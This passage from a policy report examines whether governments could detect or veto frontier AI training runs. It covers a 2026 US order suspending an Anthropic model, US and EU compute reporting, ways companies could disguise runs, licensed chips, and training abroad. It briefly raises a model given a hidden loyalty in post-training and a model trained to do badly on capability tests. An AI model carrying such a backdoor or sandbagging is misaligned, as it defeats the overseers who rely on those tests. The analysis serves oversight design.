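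The episode is also evidence about how well an agency could judge a model before training. Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable 5 before release. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the launch. Another source told Axios only that the government had not objected. Three days after the launch, officials wanted the model withdrawn. They changed their minds even though they had examined a finished system, which an agency deciding on a training permit could not do.

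### How an export rule reached a chatbot

Lutnick used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send sensitive technology abroad. The department usually publishes lists of controlled items, but it can also tell a single company privately that certain transactions now need a licence. It does this through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect without public notice. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

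Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown described in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia will obtain an item. Lutnick did not mention the jailbreak.

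The order covered people inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco, the law treats this as an export to Canada. Lutnick extended this rule by treating use of a model over the internet as a release of the model itself. Under that reading, a Canadian who types a question into Fable 5 and gets an answer has received an export.

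This last step drew the most criticism. Mayer Brown notes that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department issued opinions that remote use of software, without any transfer of the underlying technology or source code, is not an export, and that a bill before Congress would grant the very power Lutnick assumed he had. The firm also found no precedent for using a rule about military intelligence in certain countries to restrict every foreigner in the world. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never before used the 2018 power over emerging technologies. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the department, thought the letter so badly drafted that it "might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. (An API is the channel through which other software uses a model.)

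Commerce could argue that letting someone use a model amounts to releasing its technology because of distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The regulations expressly exclude the finished programs that computers run from the deemed-export rule, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct source code from them. The essay accepts that giving someone the weights probably is a release of technology. So the legal basis for control is stronger when a company sends its weights to a foreign country or gives them to foreign staff than when it sells answers to foreign customers, which was the main thing Lutnick stopped.

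Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. One of them was Obernolte, whose own draft bill would rely on voluntary standards. Five days later Legion LegalTech, a legal software company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), and argued that the government had exceeded its statutory powers. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after the suit. No court appears to have ruled on whether the order was lawful, so he or a successor could issue a similar one.

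On 2 June, ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that let companies cooperate voluntarily with the government before releasing frontier models. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as Spencer Fane quotes it. Officials were to have up to 30 days' access to a frontier model before release, and national security and cybersecurity agencies had 60 days to develop a classified process for deciding which models count as frontier models. The letter made this voluntary arrangement hard to refuse. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person told Axios, calling the result a "de-facto licensing regime".

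### What Anthropic still had

On one reading, the suspension shows that a government can halt sales of a leading company's best product within hours. Herrera and Nolan put Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion, and the company had confidentially filed to go public. Anthropic believed the order was mistaken, and lawyers outside the company doubted that it was legal, but Anthropic obeyed the same evening. Its other models stayed available, whereas withholding a charter under the Sanders–Casar bill would disrupt the whole business.

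On the other reading, the government stopped sales but left Anthropic with the capability. Anthropic had already trained the model, and Lutnick did not require it to delete or hand over the weights. The shutdown was only partial outside the company too, because some organisations kept access to Mythos Preview, an earlier version, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

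It is unclear whether Anthropic's American staff kept using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 during the suspension. On 12 June the company announced that it was disabling the models for "all our customers" and removing access for "all users", but it did not explain whether that included employees. Its account of 30 June doesn't settle the question either. The order did not prohibit American staff from using the models, since the licence requirement applied only to foreign persons. Anthropic trained the new classifier during the suspension, and government researchers tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. But engineers can do much of that work with recorded conversations, so it is weak evidence that staff were using the models for anything else.

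The restriction covers only foreigners, which leaves a large gap if a chief executive is planning a power grab. He could run the model on American computers with American staff, and nothing would cross a border or reach a foreign person. Many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals (Albergotti, 2026, *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*), so losing the company's foreign engineers would hurt. But it would also leave fewer people who might notice what he was doing.

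Anthropic's obedience is also weak evidence about what such a person would do. The company had customers to win back and a share sale to protect, and it expected to get its models back. Someone who expected to control the government within a year would have much less to lose by ignoring a letter. A long ban on sales might still weaken his company, but Anthropic lost sales of its two best models for less than three weeks, too short a time to show how much.

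A ban on internal use would also be much harder to check. Anyone with an account could see on 12 June that Fable 5 was gone. If Lutnick had ordered Anthropic to stop using the model internally, he would have had to rely on its employees, or on the cloud companies whose data centres it uses, to find out whether it had complied. The government learned of the jailbreak because Amazon's researchers could test a model that was on sale, which they could not have done if Anthropic had used the model only internally.

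## Undeclared and disguised training runs under the US and EU reporting rules

Outsiders can test a model on sale but not a training run, so governments have mostly relied on companies to report their own runs. The United States required such reports from October 2023 to January 2025, and the European Union requires them now. Neither rule lets officials refuse a run, but an agency with a training veto would need to know about runs, and these rules are the best available evidence of what it could learn from companies.

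### What companies had to report

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (Federal Register, 2023). The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. A company had to describe its current and planned training, its defences against hackers, the results of its safety tests, and who owned and possessed the model's weights. Biden presumably asked about the weights because of the risk of theft, but an agency worried about a corporate power grab would also want to know how few people could use them.

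The order separately required anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and capacity. It defined such a cluster as linked machines in one data centre with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Many developers rent computers from cloud companies, so this gave officials a second source of information about the same activity.

Commerce relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president gather information from industry for national defence. It sent companies a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024. That September, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, a company would email the bureau a list of the large runs and clusters it planned for the next six months. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would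 have 30 days to answer. The bureau estimated that this would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, about the work of two and a half full-time employees. It thought that between zero and 15 companies would exceed the thresholds, because virtually no model then in use had needed 10^26 FLOP to train.

The US reporting system was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's database entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* had found the main legal objections to the order weak, but noted that earlier surveys under section 705 had covered an industry at one moment,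 while Biden wanted reports indefinitely. It also concluded that existing powers could not support a full licensing system. A lasting veto would therefore need an act of Congress, which a new president could not cancel alone.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The two weeks normally start before the crossing, because companies reserve the computers for a large run well in advance, according to the Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*). The notice must include the company's estimate of the compute and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.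 A company can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can reject the argument.

The AI Act's duties fall on companies that put a model on the EU market, wherever they train it, so the Commission has some authority over American companies. But a company that trained a model in Texas, kept it for its own use and sold nothing in Europe that depended on it would not have to notify the Commission.

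### How officials would discover a false or missing report

American officials could use the Defense Production Act to demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, so an executive who lied would risk legal penalties. But officials would first need a reason to investigate, which could come from comparing the reports on clusters with the reports on training runs. If a cloud company reported an enormous new cluster and the developer renting it reported no large run, an official could ask what the cluster was for. This comparison is much less useful when the developer owns its data centres, because it then writes both reports.

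The European Commission can classify a model that nobody declared to it, and a scientific panel can alert it to one. The Commission can also request information, evaluate models and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, and its full powers took effect in August 2026, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. If a company sold an undeclared model as good as its rivals' declared ones, competitors and researchers would quickly notice, but they would not have that chance with a model the company never released.

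Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that both systems rely on figures the companies calculate themselves, and that neither government has an independent technical way to check them. He gives the American order some credit for showing that officials can run such a reporting system. Nobody has tested how accurate the reports would be if a company tried to mislead officials.

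### How easily a large company could hide a run

Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, and a training run gets 40% of that in practice. Then 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second. At that rate they reach 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

| Size of the run | Time on 100,000 chips | Time on 1,000,000 chips |
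|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP (US threshold) | 29 days | 2.9 days |

At full theoretical speed, 100,000 of these chips perform 10^20 operations per second, which was the reporting threshold for clusters in Biden's order. A company with a cluster just large enough to report would need about a month to complete a reportable training run. A company with a million chips could complete the same run in a month using a tenth of them.

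Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, notes that the power consumption and footprint of a data centre of that size make it visible to anyone who watches the electricity grid or buys satellite images. But the government already knows where the company's data centres are. It needs to know which of the thousands of jobs inside them are regulated runs, which satellite images can't show.

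A power meter does a little better, because training draws a lot of electricity steadily for a long time. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, an openly published language model, whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or a constant 150 kilowatts. In a data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts, a run of that size would be hard to distinguish from daily variation. Modern runs are far larger, but if a company moves a tenth of its chips from answering customers' questions to training a model, total power use may change little because those chips were already drawing power. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

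Software can also sort jobs by their use of power, memory and networks. In tests that Ansari reviews, such classifiers recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. Even if they did as well in an AI company's data centre, an inspector who applied one to 1,000 jobs would get about 50 wrong answers. The larger difficulty is that AI companies legally train models all day. A classifier can pick out training, but it can't detect that several training jobs are building one model, or that the company has labelled a new frontier model as routine research. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against a company that disguises its jobs.

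Under the bureau's proposal, a company that decided in late April on a 29-day run could finish it before its next notice was due on 15 July, and could legally wait until then to report it. That delay is tolerable in a system that only collects information. An agency with a veto would need an application before each run, and would have to notice within days if a company started without one.

### What counts towards the threshold

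Training a model happens in stages, so a law has to specify which stages count toward its compute threshold. Biden's order counted all the compute used to train a model. The bureau's proposed rule applied to any "training run" above 10^26 operations, without making clear whether the main run and several rounds of post-training count as one run or many. A company trying to stay under the threshold would argue that they are separate runs.

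The EU's rules are stricter. The European Commission (2025) attached an annex on training compute to its guidelines for the AI Act. According to PPC Land, a company must count the computation that directly contributes to the model's parameters, including the main run, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material written by another model). Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) adds that a company that makes a small model by compressing or imitating a large one must count the large one's compute too. Otherwise, a model with most of a frontier model's abilities could appear to have used very little compute.

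Some companies want regulators to count less compute. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, asks regulators to stop tracking compute used to generate synthetic data, on the grounds that this compute has no direct connection to the data a company finally trains on. This is a fair accounting objection, since a company may discard most of the data it generates. But synthetic data can also pass abilities from one model to another, so leaving out the compute used to generate it would omit part of what makes the new model capable.

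Under both the US and EU rules, experiments count toward the reporting threshold only if they feed into the final model. A company that trains ten separate models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each has used 9 × 10^25 in total, but it need not notify the Commission because each model is below the EU threshold. The company may learn from these models how to get more capability out of each operation, so that its next model is much better than its compute would lead regulators to expect. Better auditing would not help, because the company has not lied. Regulators would need a lower threshold, or a rule requiring the company to report all its large experiments as a group.

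The EU also requires little reporting when a finished model is changed. When another company modifies the model, that company takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is 10^25 FLOP, the same as the threshold for a new model. This spares thousands of small firms that adapt models for ordinary purposes from those duties. Article 52 requires the original developer to give notice when a model meets the threshold, but not each time the developer trains it further. The developer could therefore give a declared model a hidden loyalty in post-training without having to file another notice.

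### Registering chips and accounting for their use

Rahman modelled evasion of compute thresholds and found that developers could exceed existing and proposed ones, at extra cost, using hardware below the proposed registration limits. Rahman proposes combining chip registries with whistleblower programmes, challenge inspections and ordinary intelligence work. These measures suit a developer with hidden computers, but the company best placed to seize power probably has huge, publicly known data centres and would hide a run mostly by falsifying records.

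A chip registry would record who holds each advanced chip and when the chip changes hands or goes out of service. It needs no new technology, and Belfield notes that many steps of the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, so officials would have few places to start counting. They would still have to trace the chips that companies bought before the registry began. Google designs its own AI chips, so officials would need to check its entries against the records of the factories that make them. With a registry in place, a developer that wanted an unregistered data centre would have to smuggle chips or make them. The registry could also store location reports from the chips, which matter most when a company trains abroad, but it could not record what the chips are used for.

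To find undeclared training runs, an agency would need compute accounting, which compares the capacity a company owns with the jobs it says it ran. Cloud companies already keep much of the data for billing, including the type of chip, the hours of use, the power and the network traffic. Ansari rates these records as usable now. Under one proposal he describes, a cloud company would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approached a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. But its records don't show what the customer rented from a competitor, and they don't cover a developer that runs its own data centres.

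Auditing such a developer would require very precise accounts. A million chips running at 40% of their theoretical speed perform about 10^27 operations in a month. If they actually ran at 44%, the extra work would come to about 10^26 operations, enough for a complete regulated run. To catch it, the auditor would have to know the chips' real efficiency to within a few percentage points, but efficiency varies from job to job and the company measures it. To catch a run of 10^25, the auditor would have to tell 40% from 40.4%.

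Chips could provide better measurements. H100s already have counters that record operations, memory use and traffic between chips. Ansari considers these counters the weakest option against a company that wants to cheat, because they were designed for finding bugs and the chip's low-level software can access them. They would suit a regulator dealing with cooperative companies. The random cryptographic challenges that Belfield describes would be harder to fool, but they show only whether a chip is busy. Belfield suggests that inspectors also visit data centres and check the usage reports against what they find, which would at least force a dishonest company to falsify several kinds of record consistently.

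### Employees and surprise inspections

Engineers know things that meters can't show, such as which jobs belong together, what the company calls the model internally, and whether it is much larger than the last one. Rahman lists whistleblower programmes among the most effective measures, and a legislature could create one without waiting for new hardware. A good programme would let employees report directly to the agency despite any confidentiality agreement and protect them from dismissal. A reward would also help, since somebody who reports an AI company may give up shares worth millions.

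Section 4.2 of Biden's order set up no channel of this kind. Because the Defense Production Act keeps companies' reports confidential, an engineer working on a very large run also had no easy way to find out whether the company had declared it. The EU does better because the Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk, where employees can look for theirs, although the Commission may leave out trade secrets. A training permit could go further and carry a public number that the company must show to everyone working on the run, much as builders display a permit at a construction site. Staff would then know that a run without a number was illegal.

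A careful company could give each team only a small part of the work, or tell everyone the model was a harmless research project. Whistleblowing will also offer less protection as companies automate their research.

Challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand access to a site at short notice, would let officials act on a tip. Arms control treaties use the same idea, and the Defense Production Act already contained the legal power to enter premises. An inspector could compare the company's job records with its declarations, look for stored copies of undeclared models, and interview staff separately. These inspections depend on good records and enough inspectors who understand the work. An inspector would learn almost nothing from looking at the racks, and may not learn much more from the logs if the company can rewrite them.

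The agency is more likely to catch a slow project because, as Rahman observes, the chance of detection builds up as an operation continues. If tips and inspections together had a 5% chance of exposing a secret project in any month, the chance would reach 71% after two years. But a company with a million chips could finish its run in days, and at the same monthly rate the agency would have almost no chance of detecting it during training. The agency would more likely find out afterwards, when the company already had the model.

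### Chips that need a licence

All these methods are meant to catch a company that has already started training. Another approach is to build chips that won't run large jobs without permission. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the most developed version, called flexHEG. The manufacturer would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, smaller processor, the guarantee processor. Everything going into or out of the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could therefore detect what job the chip was running.

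The guarantee processors in a data centre could also exchange signed messages to add up the work of thousands of chips on one model, and certify that the total was below some limit without revealing anything else about the model. To enforce a training veto, the agency would issue a digital licence with an expiry date, and the processors would block any job above the threshold unless they held a valid licence. If somebody tried to open the case, a separate system would erase the secret keys the processor uses to sign its messages, and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The designers suggest that each processor might have to install an update every few months or stop working, so that an agency could change the rules as technology improved.

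With licensed chips, a company that stayed silent could not start training, so the agency would not have to find it, whereas under a reporting duty the company can train its model unless an official finds out in time. An overworked or timid agency would also be a smaller problem, since failing to answer an application would have the same effect as refusing it. The drawback is that honest companies would have to wait too.

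Ansari also describes a cheaper design in which the manufacturer scatters thousands of tiny locks across the chip. Each lock would allow a set amount of computation, then need a new signed licence. Ten thousand locks of 40,000 transistors each would take 400 million transistors, half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. An attacker would have to defeat a great many locks, but each would be exposed on the chip's surface. The flexHEG case, by contrast, protects everything at once and fails completely if somebody breaks it.

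None of this is ready. Some chips already have the necessary encryption, but when Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025, it did not yet work across the many chips a large training run requires. They are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and to enforce simpler rules. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip down. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop licensing hardware, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. If they had started when his paper appeared in April 2026, most of the relevant chips would have it between late 2031 and 2034. Until then, a company could train on the chips it already has.

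Petrie and colleagues want their cases to withstand attacks by governments, because they hope rival states will rely on them to check one another. A national veto might manage with weaker protection. Ansari argues that it is enough for tampering to leave traces, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use. That standard works fairly well for a company on its own government's territory, since police can act on a broken seal, but less well if the company needs only a few days after breaking the seals to get the model it wants.

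Licensed chips would also enforce only the conditions written into the licence, so a company with a valid licence could still train a model with a hidden loyalty. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processors could require tests during training and halt it if the model became too capable. They admit it is very hard to make such tests work against a developer who trains the model to do badly on them.

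Whoever held the licensing keys could stop large training runs at every company in the country, or let only one company continue. A president planning to seize power would want those keys, and so would a chief executive with friends in the agency. Petrie and colleagues would let several states share control of the rules, and their design includes workloads that no authority could later forbid. Within one country, a legislature could require two independent bodies to approve any change to the rules, so that capturing the agency would not be enough to exempt a favoured company.

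## Training abroad: Chinese firms in Southeast Asia and American firms in the Gulf

Even an agency that could identify every training job in its own country's data centres would have no inspectors in Johor or Abu Dhabi. Companies already do a lot of AI work abroad, for reasons unrelated to training permits. Chinese developers rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia because American rules stop them from buying the best ones. American developers are building in the Gulf, where power, land and investors' money are plentiful. Their experience is still good evidence of which governments can stop a training run once the computers are in another country.

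### Renting the chips China cannot buy

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended the restriction to chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the bureau did not say whether the rule covered a Malaysian data centre that kept the chips and sold computing time to a Chinese customer. Companies acted as though it did not, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

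The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training their newest models in Southeast Asia. Earlier that year, the Wall Street Journal described four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. At eight chips per server, that is 2,400 chips, which would take about four months to reach 10^25 FLOP at the chip speed and efficiency assumed in the earlier examples. Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*, citing a New York Times report, says that a Malaysian data centre called A201, due to open in 2027, will hold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers and probably serve a large Chinese technology company.

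The bureau released a rule against these rentals on 16 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives companies from China, or from other countries under a US arms embargo, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is the bureau's measure of chip speed, and National Law Review calculates that 12 million units equals 758 H100s. On the same assumptions as before, that many chips would take a little over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. A Chinese developer can therefore still rent enough for small projects without anyone needing a licence, and the bureau will consider larger requests case by case.

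A Chinese company gains little by using a front company, because the rule also covers customers that train models on its behalf, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. The rule counts chips at separate sites together if a network links them. But it does not apply to data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported those chips. A Chinese developer could rent 10,000 chips in Virginia without breaking this rule, though American officials would at least know where the chips were.

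The bureau also claims that the 2023 rule prohibited large rentals all along, which would make years of apparently lawful business illegal. The claim is open to challenge, but a company that moves a training run abroad on its lawyers' advice faces the risk that officials will later reinterpret the rules in the same way.

### What investigators have established about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with a Malaysian subsidiary called Speedmatrix, is the most prominent intermediary in this trade. It reportedly bought $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips between June 2024 and February 2026, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*. Investigators want to know whether it sent any of the chips on to China.

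The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to a joint statement published by the Department of Justice (2026). In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, so it is unclear who supplied the chips in the later months of the reported purchases. American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company that month and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, but it has announced no charges against Megaspeed.

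On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so anyone sending them American goods or technology needs a licence and will probably not get one. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), did not claim that any had taken place.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that its hardware had left the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, but his trade ministry said it had never cleared the company and was still checking customs records. Singapore has charged other firms over 917 servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Trade records reportedly show more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology to Speedmatrix in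 a year, but these are weak evidence of wrongdoing because Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips. Malaysia has required a permit to re-export the chips since July 2025, and says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and the company's models were offline within five hours. But the department took about two years to put Megaspeed on its blacklist, though Nvidia had officially stopped selling to Megaspeed well before then. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reported that Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, was among those who complained about the delay. Some of the delay was probably unavoidable, since the chips were in one foreign country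 and Megaspeed was in another, but a training run would have finished long before the listing.

### American data centres in the Gulf

In May 2025 OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster on an Abu Dhabi campus that may eventually reach five gigawatts. G42 would build the cluster, OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle would operate it, and the first 200 megawatts would start up in 2026. That November, Elon Musk's xAI and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia. These are planned capacities, and large data centres often open late.

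An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 200 megawatts would power about 140,000 of them. They could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in three weeks. The first stage in Abu Dhabi would therefore be large enough for a run that every US proposal with a compute threshold would cover if it took place in the United States.

The Emirati government could stop such a run most easily, because it controls the territory and the electricity supply, and G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser. Washington has no police there, but it could order OpenAI and Oracle, both American companies, to stop, and it could block further chip deliveries. Since November 2023, the United States has required licences for advanced chips sent to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with a presumption of approval, according to Mondaq's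 *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023).

Washington gives its own companies fairly easy terms. The November 2026 rule has a licence requirement for the Emirates but exempts transactions that involve only preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except where the final user has its headquarters in the United States and the parties file monthly reports. Those reports cover the type, number and destination of the chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). They could show an official that an American company had sent 100,000 chips to Brazil, but not that it was training a frontier model there.

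### What the home government can still do

A company that trains abroad still has its headquarters, most of its staff and most of its assets at home. Congress could write a training veto that applied to American companies and citizens anywhere in the world. The export rules on chipmaking are a precedent, because they restrict what Americans may do for China's advanced chip industry as well as what they may ship there. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes how regulators tried to write these limits without making it too hard for Americans to work for companies from the United States and its close allies. Under a similar veto, an American engineer who helped with an illegal run in Abu Dhabi could face prosecution on returning home. A chief executive who stayed in the Emirates or Saudi Arabia would be much harder to prosecute, because the United States has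 no extradition treaty with either country.

Frontier training also needs more money than almost any company can raise without American investors. The government could bar a company from American capital markets, or order banks to stop dealing with it. Lenders and landlords may also react to suspicion alone. In February 2026, nine months before the Entity List decision, Bridge Data Centres told its lenders that it had reassigned 68.4 megawatts of Malaysian capacity earmarked for Megaspeed to another cloud company, according to Bloomberg reporting in The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit* (2026). It is not clear that suspicion was the reason. Another Megaspeed subsidiary, which had defaulted on a land purchase, found the money within two weeks of a formal notice, and the seller's announcement did not identify the source. Financial pressure works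 slowly against a company with rich backers, and Gulf sovereign wealth funds are among the richest.

Chip exports give a home government more control, partly because the November 2026 rule still applies after delivery. If a foreign data centre later starts selling large amounts of computing time to Chinese companies, it needs the bureau's permission, even for chips it already has. Congress could enforce a training veto the same way, by requiring as a condition of every export that nobody use the chips for a very large training run without American approval. A data centre in Malaysia might ignore that condition, but it would risk losing access to the next generation of chips.

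### The diffusion rule and its replacements

The United States came closest to controlling where companies could train AI models with the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. The rule let 18 close allies import unlimited chips, all but barred sales to arms-embargoed countries, and gave every other country a default allocation of 790 million units of processing performance, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That allocation equals about 50,000 H100s. Large companies could apply for approval to build more, but had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). They could put no more than 7% in any one country outside that group.

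These limits were meant to keep most of the industry's computing capacity in friendly territory, but would not have prevented an individual training run abroad. A company with a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in Abu Dhabi and completed a 10^26 FLOP run there in about six weeks.

The diffusion rule would also have required a licence to send abroad the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10^26 FLOP or more. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), this applied to models trained in other countries too, if the data centre used chips subject to American export controls. The bureau would normally have refused the licence, except for transfers to the 18 allies and to the United States itself. An American chief executive who had trained a model in Abu Dhabi could therefore have expected permission to bring it home. The drafters aimed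 to keep powerful models from foreign adversaries, and this part of the rule would have done little to restrain an American company's own leaders.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and rescinded it in November 2026, including the licence requirement for weights. The Commerce Department can still write to individual companies, as it did to Anthropic in June. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could also add a control on AI models to a holding category in its export list, once it decides which technical characteristics make a model dangerous. Until it does, no general rule requires an American company to ask the government before sending a frontier model's weights to its own data centre in the Gulf.

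The bureau's November rule controls the sale of chips rather than their rental because of the bureau's old opinions on remote use of software. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the department regulate remote access directly. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the Senate has not. The bill's sponsors are concerned with foreign adversaries, so it would probably not affect an American company that logs in to its own cluster in Abu Dhabi from San Francisco.

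The annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century, will probably become law sooner. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach three chip bills to the defence bill.

| Measure | What it does about computing abroad | Status in early December 2026 |
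|---|---|---|
| AI diffusion rule | Capped chips by country; required licences to export the weights of the largest unpublished models | Never enforced; rescinded in November 2026 |
| Remote-access rule | Requires licences for chips going to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |
| Remote Access Security Act | Would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access directly | Passed by the House, not by the Senate |
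| AI Overwatch Act | Would ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, and remote access to them | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet law |
| Chip Security Act | Would require a way to check whether exported chips have reached banned destinations | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet law |

The third bill cleared for the defence package, the Match Act, would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

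### Chips that report their location

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act is meant to make this harder. Under the act, the Commerce Department could choose among on-site inspections, statements from the companies that hold the chips, and location checks by signal.

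A server in a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a request and timing the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds cannot be more than 500 kilometres away. A chip in Johor could answer a server in Singapore almost at once, but one in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one could be due to a slow network.

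In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says staff at Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia said it would make some foreign cloud companies use its location tool, which already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

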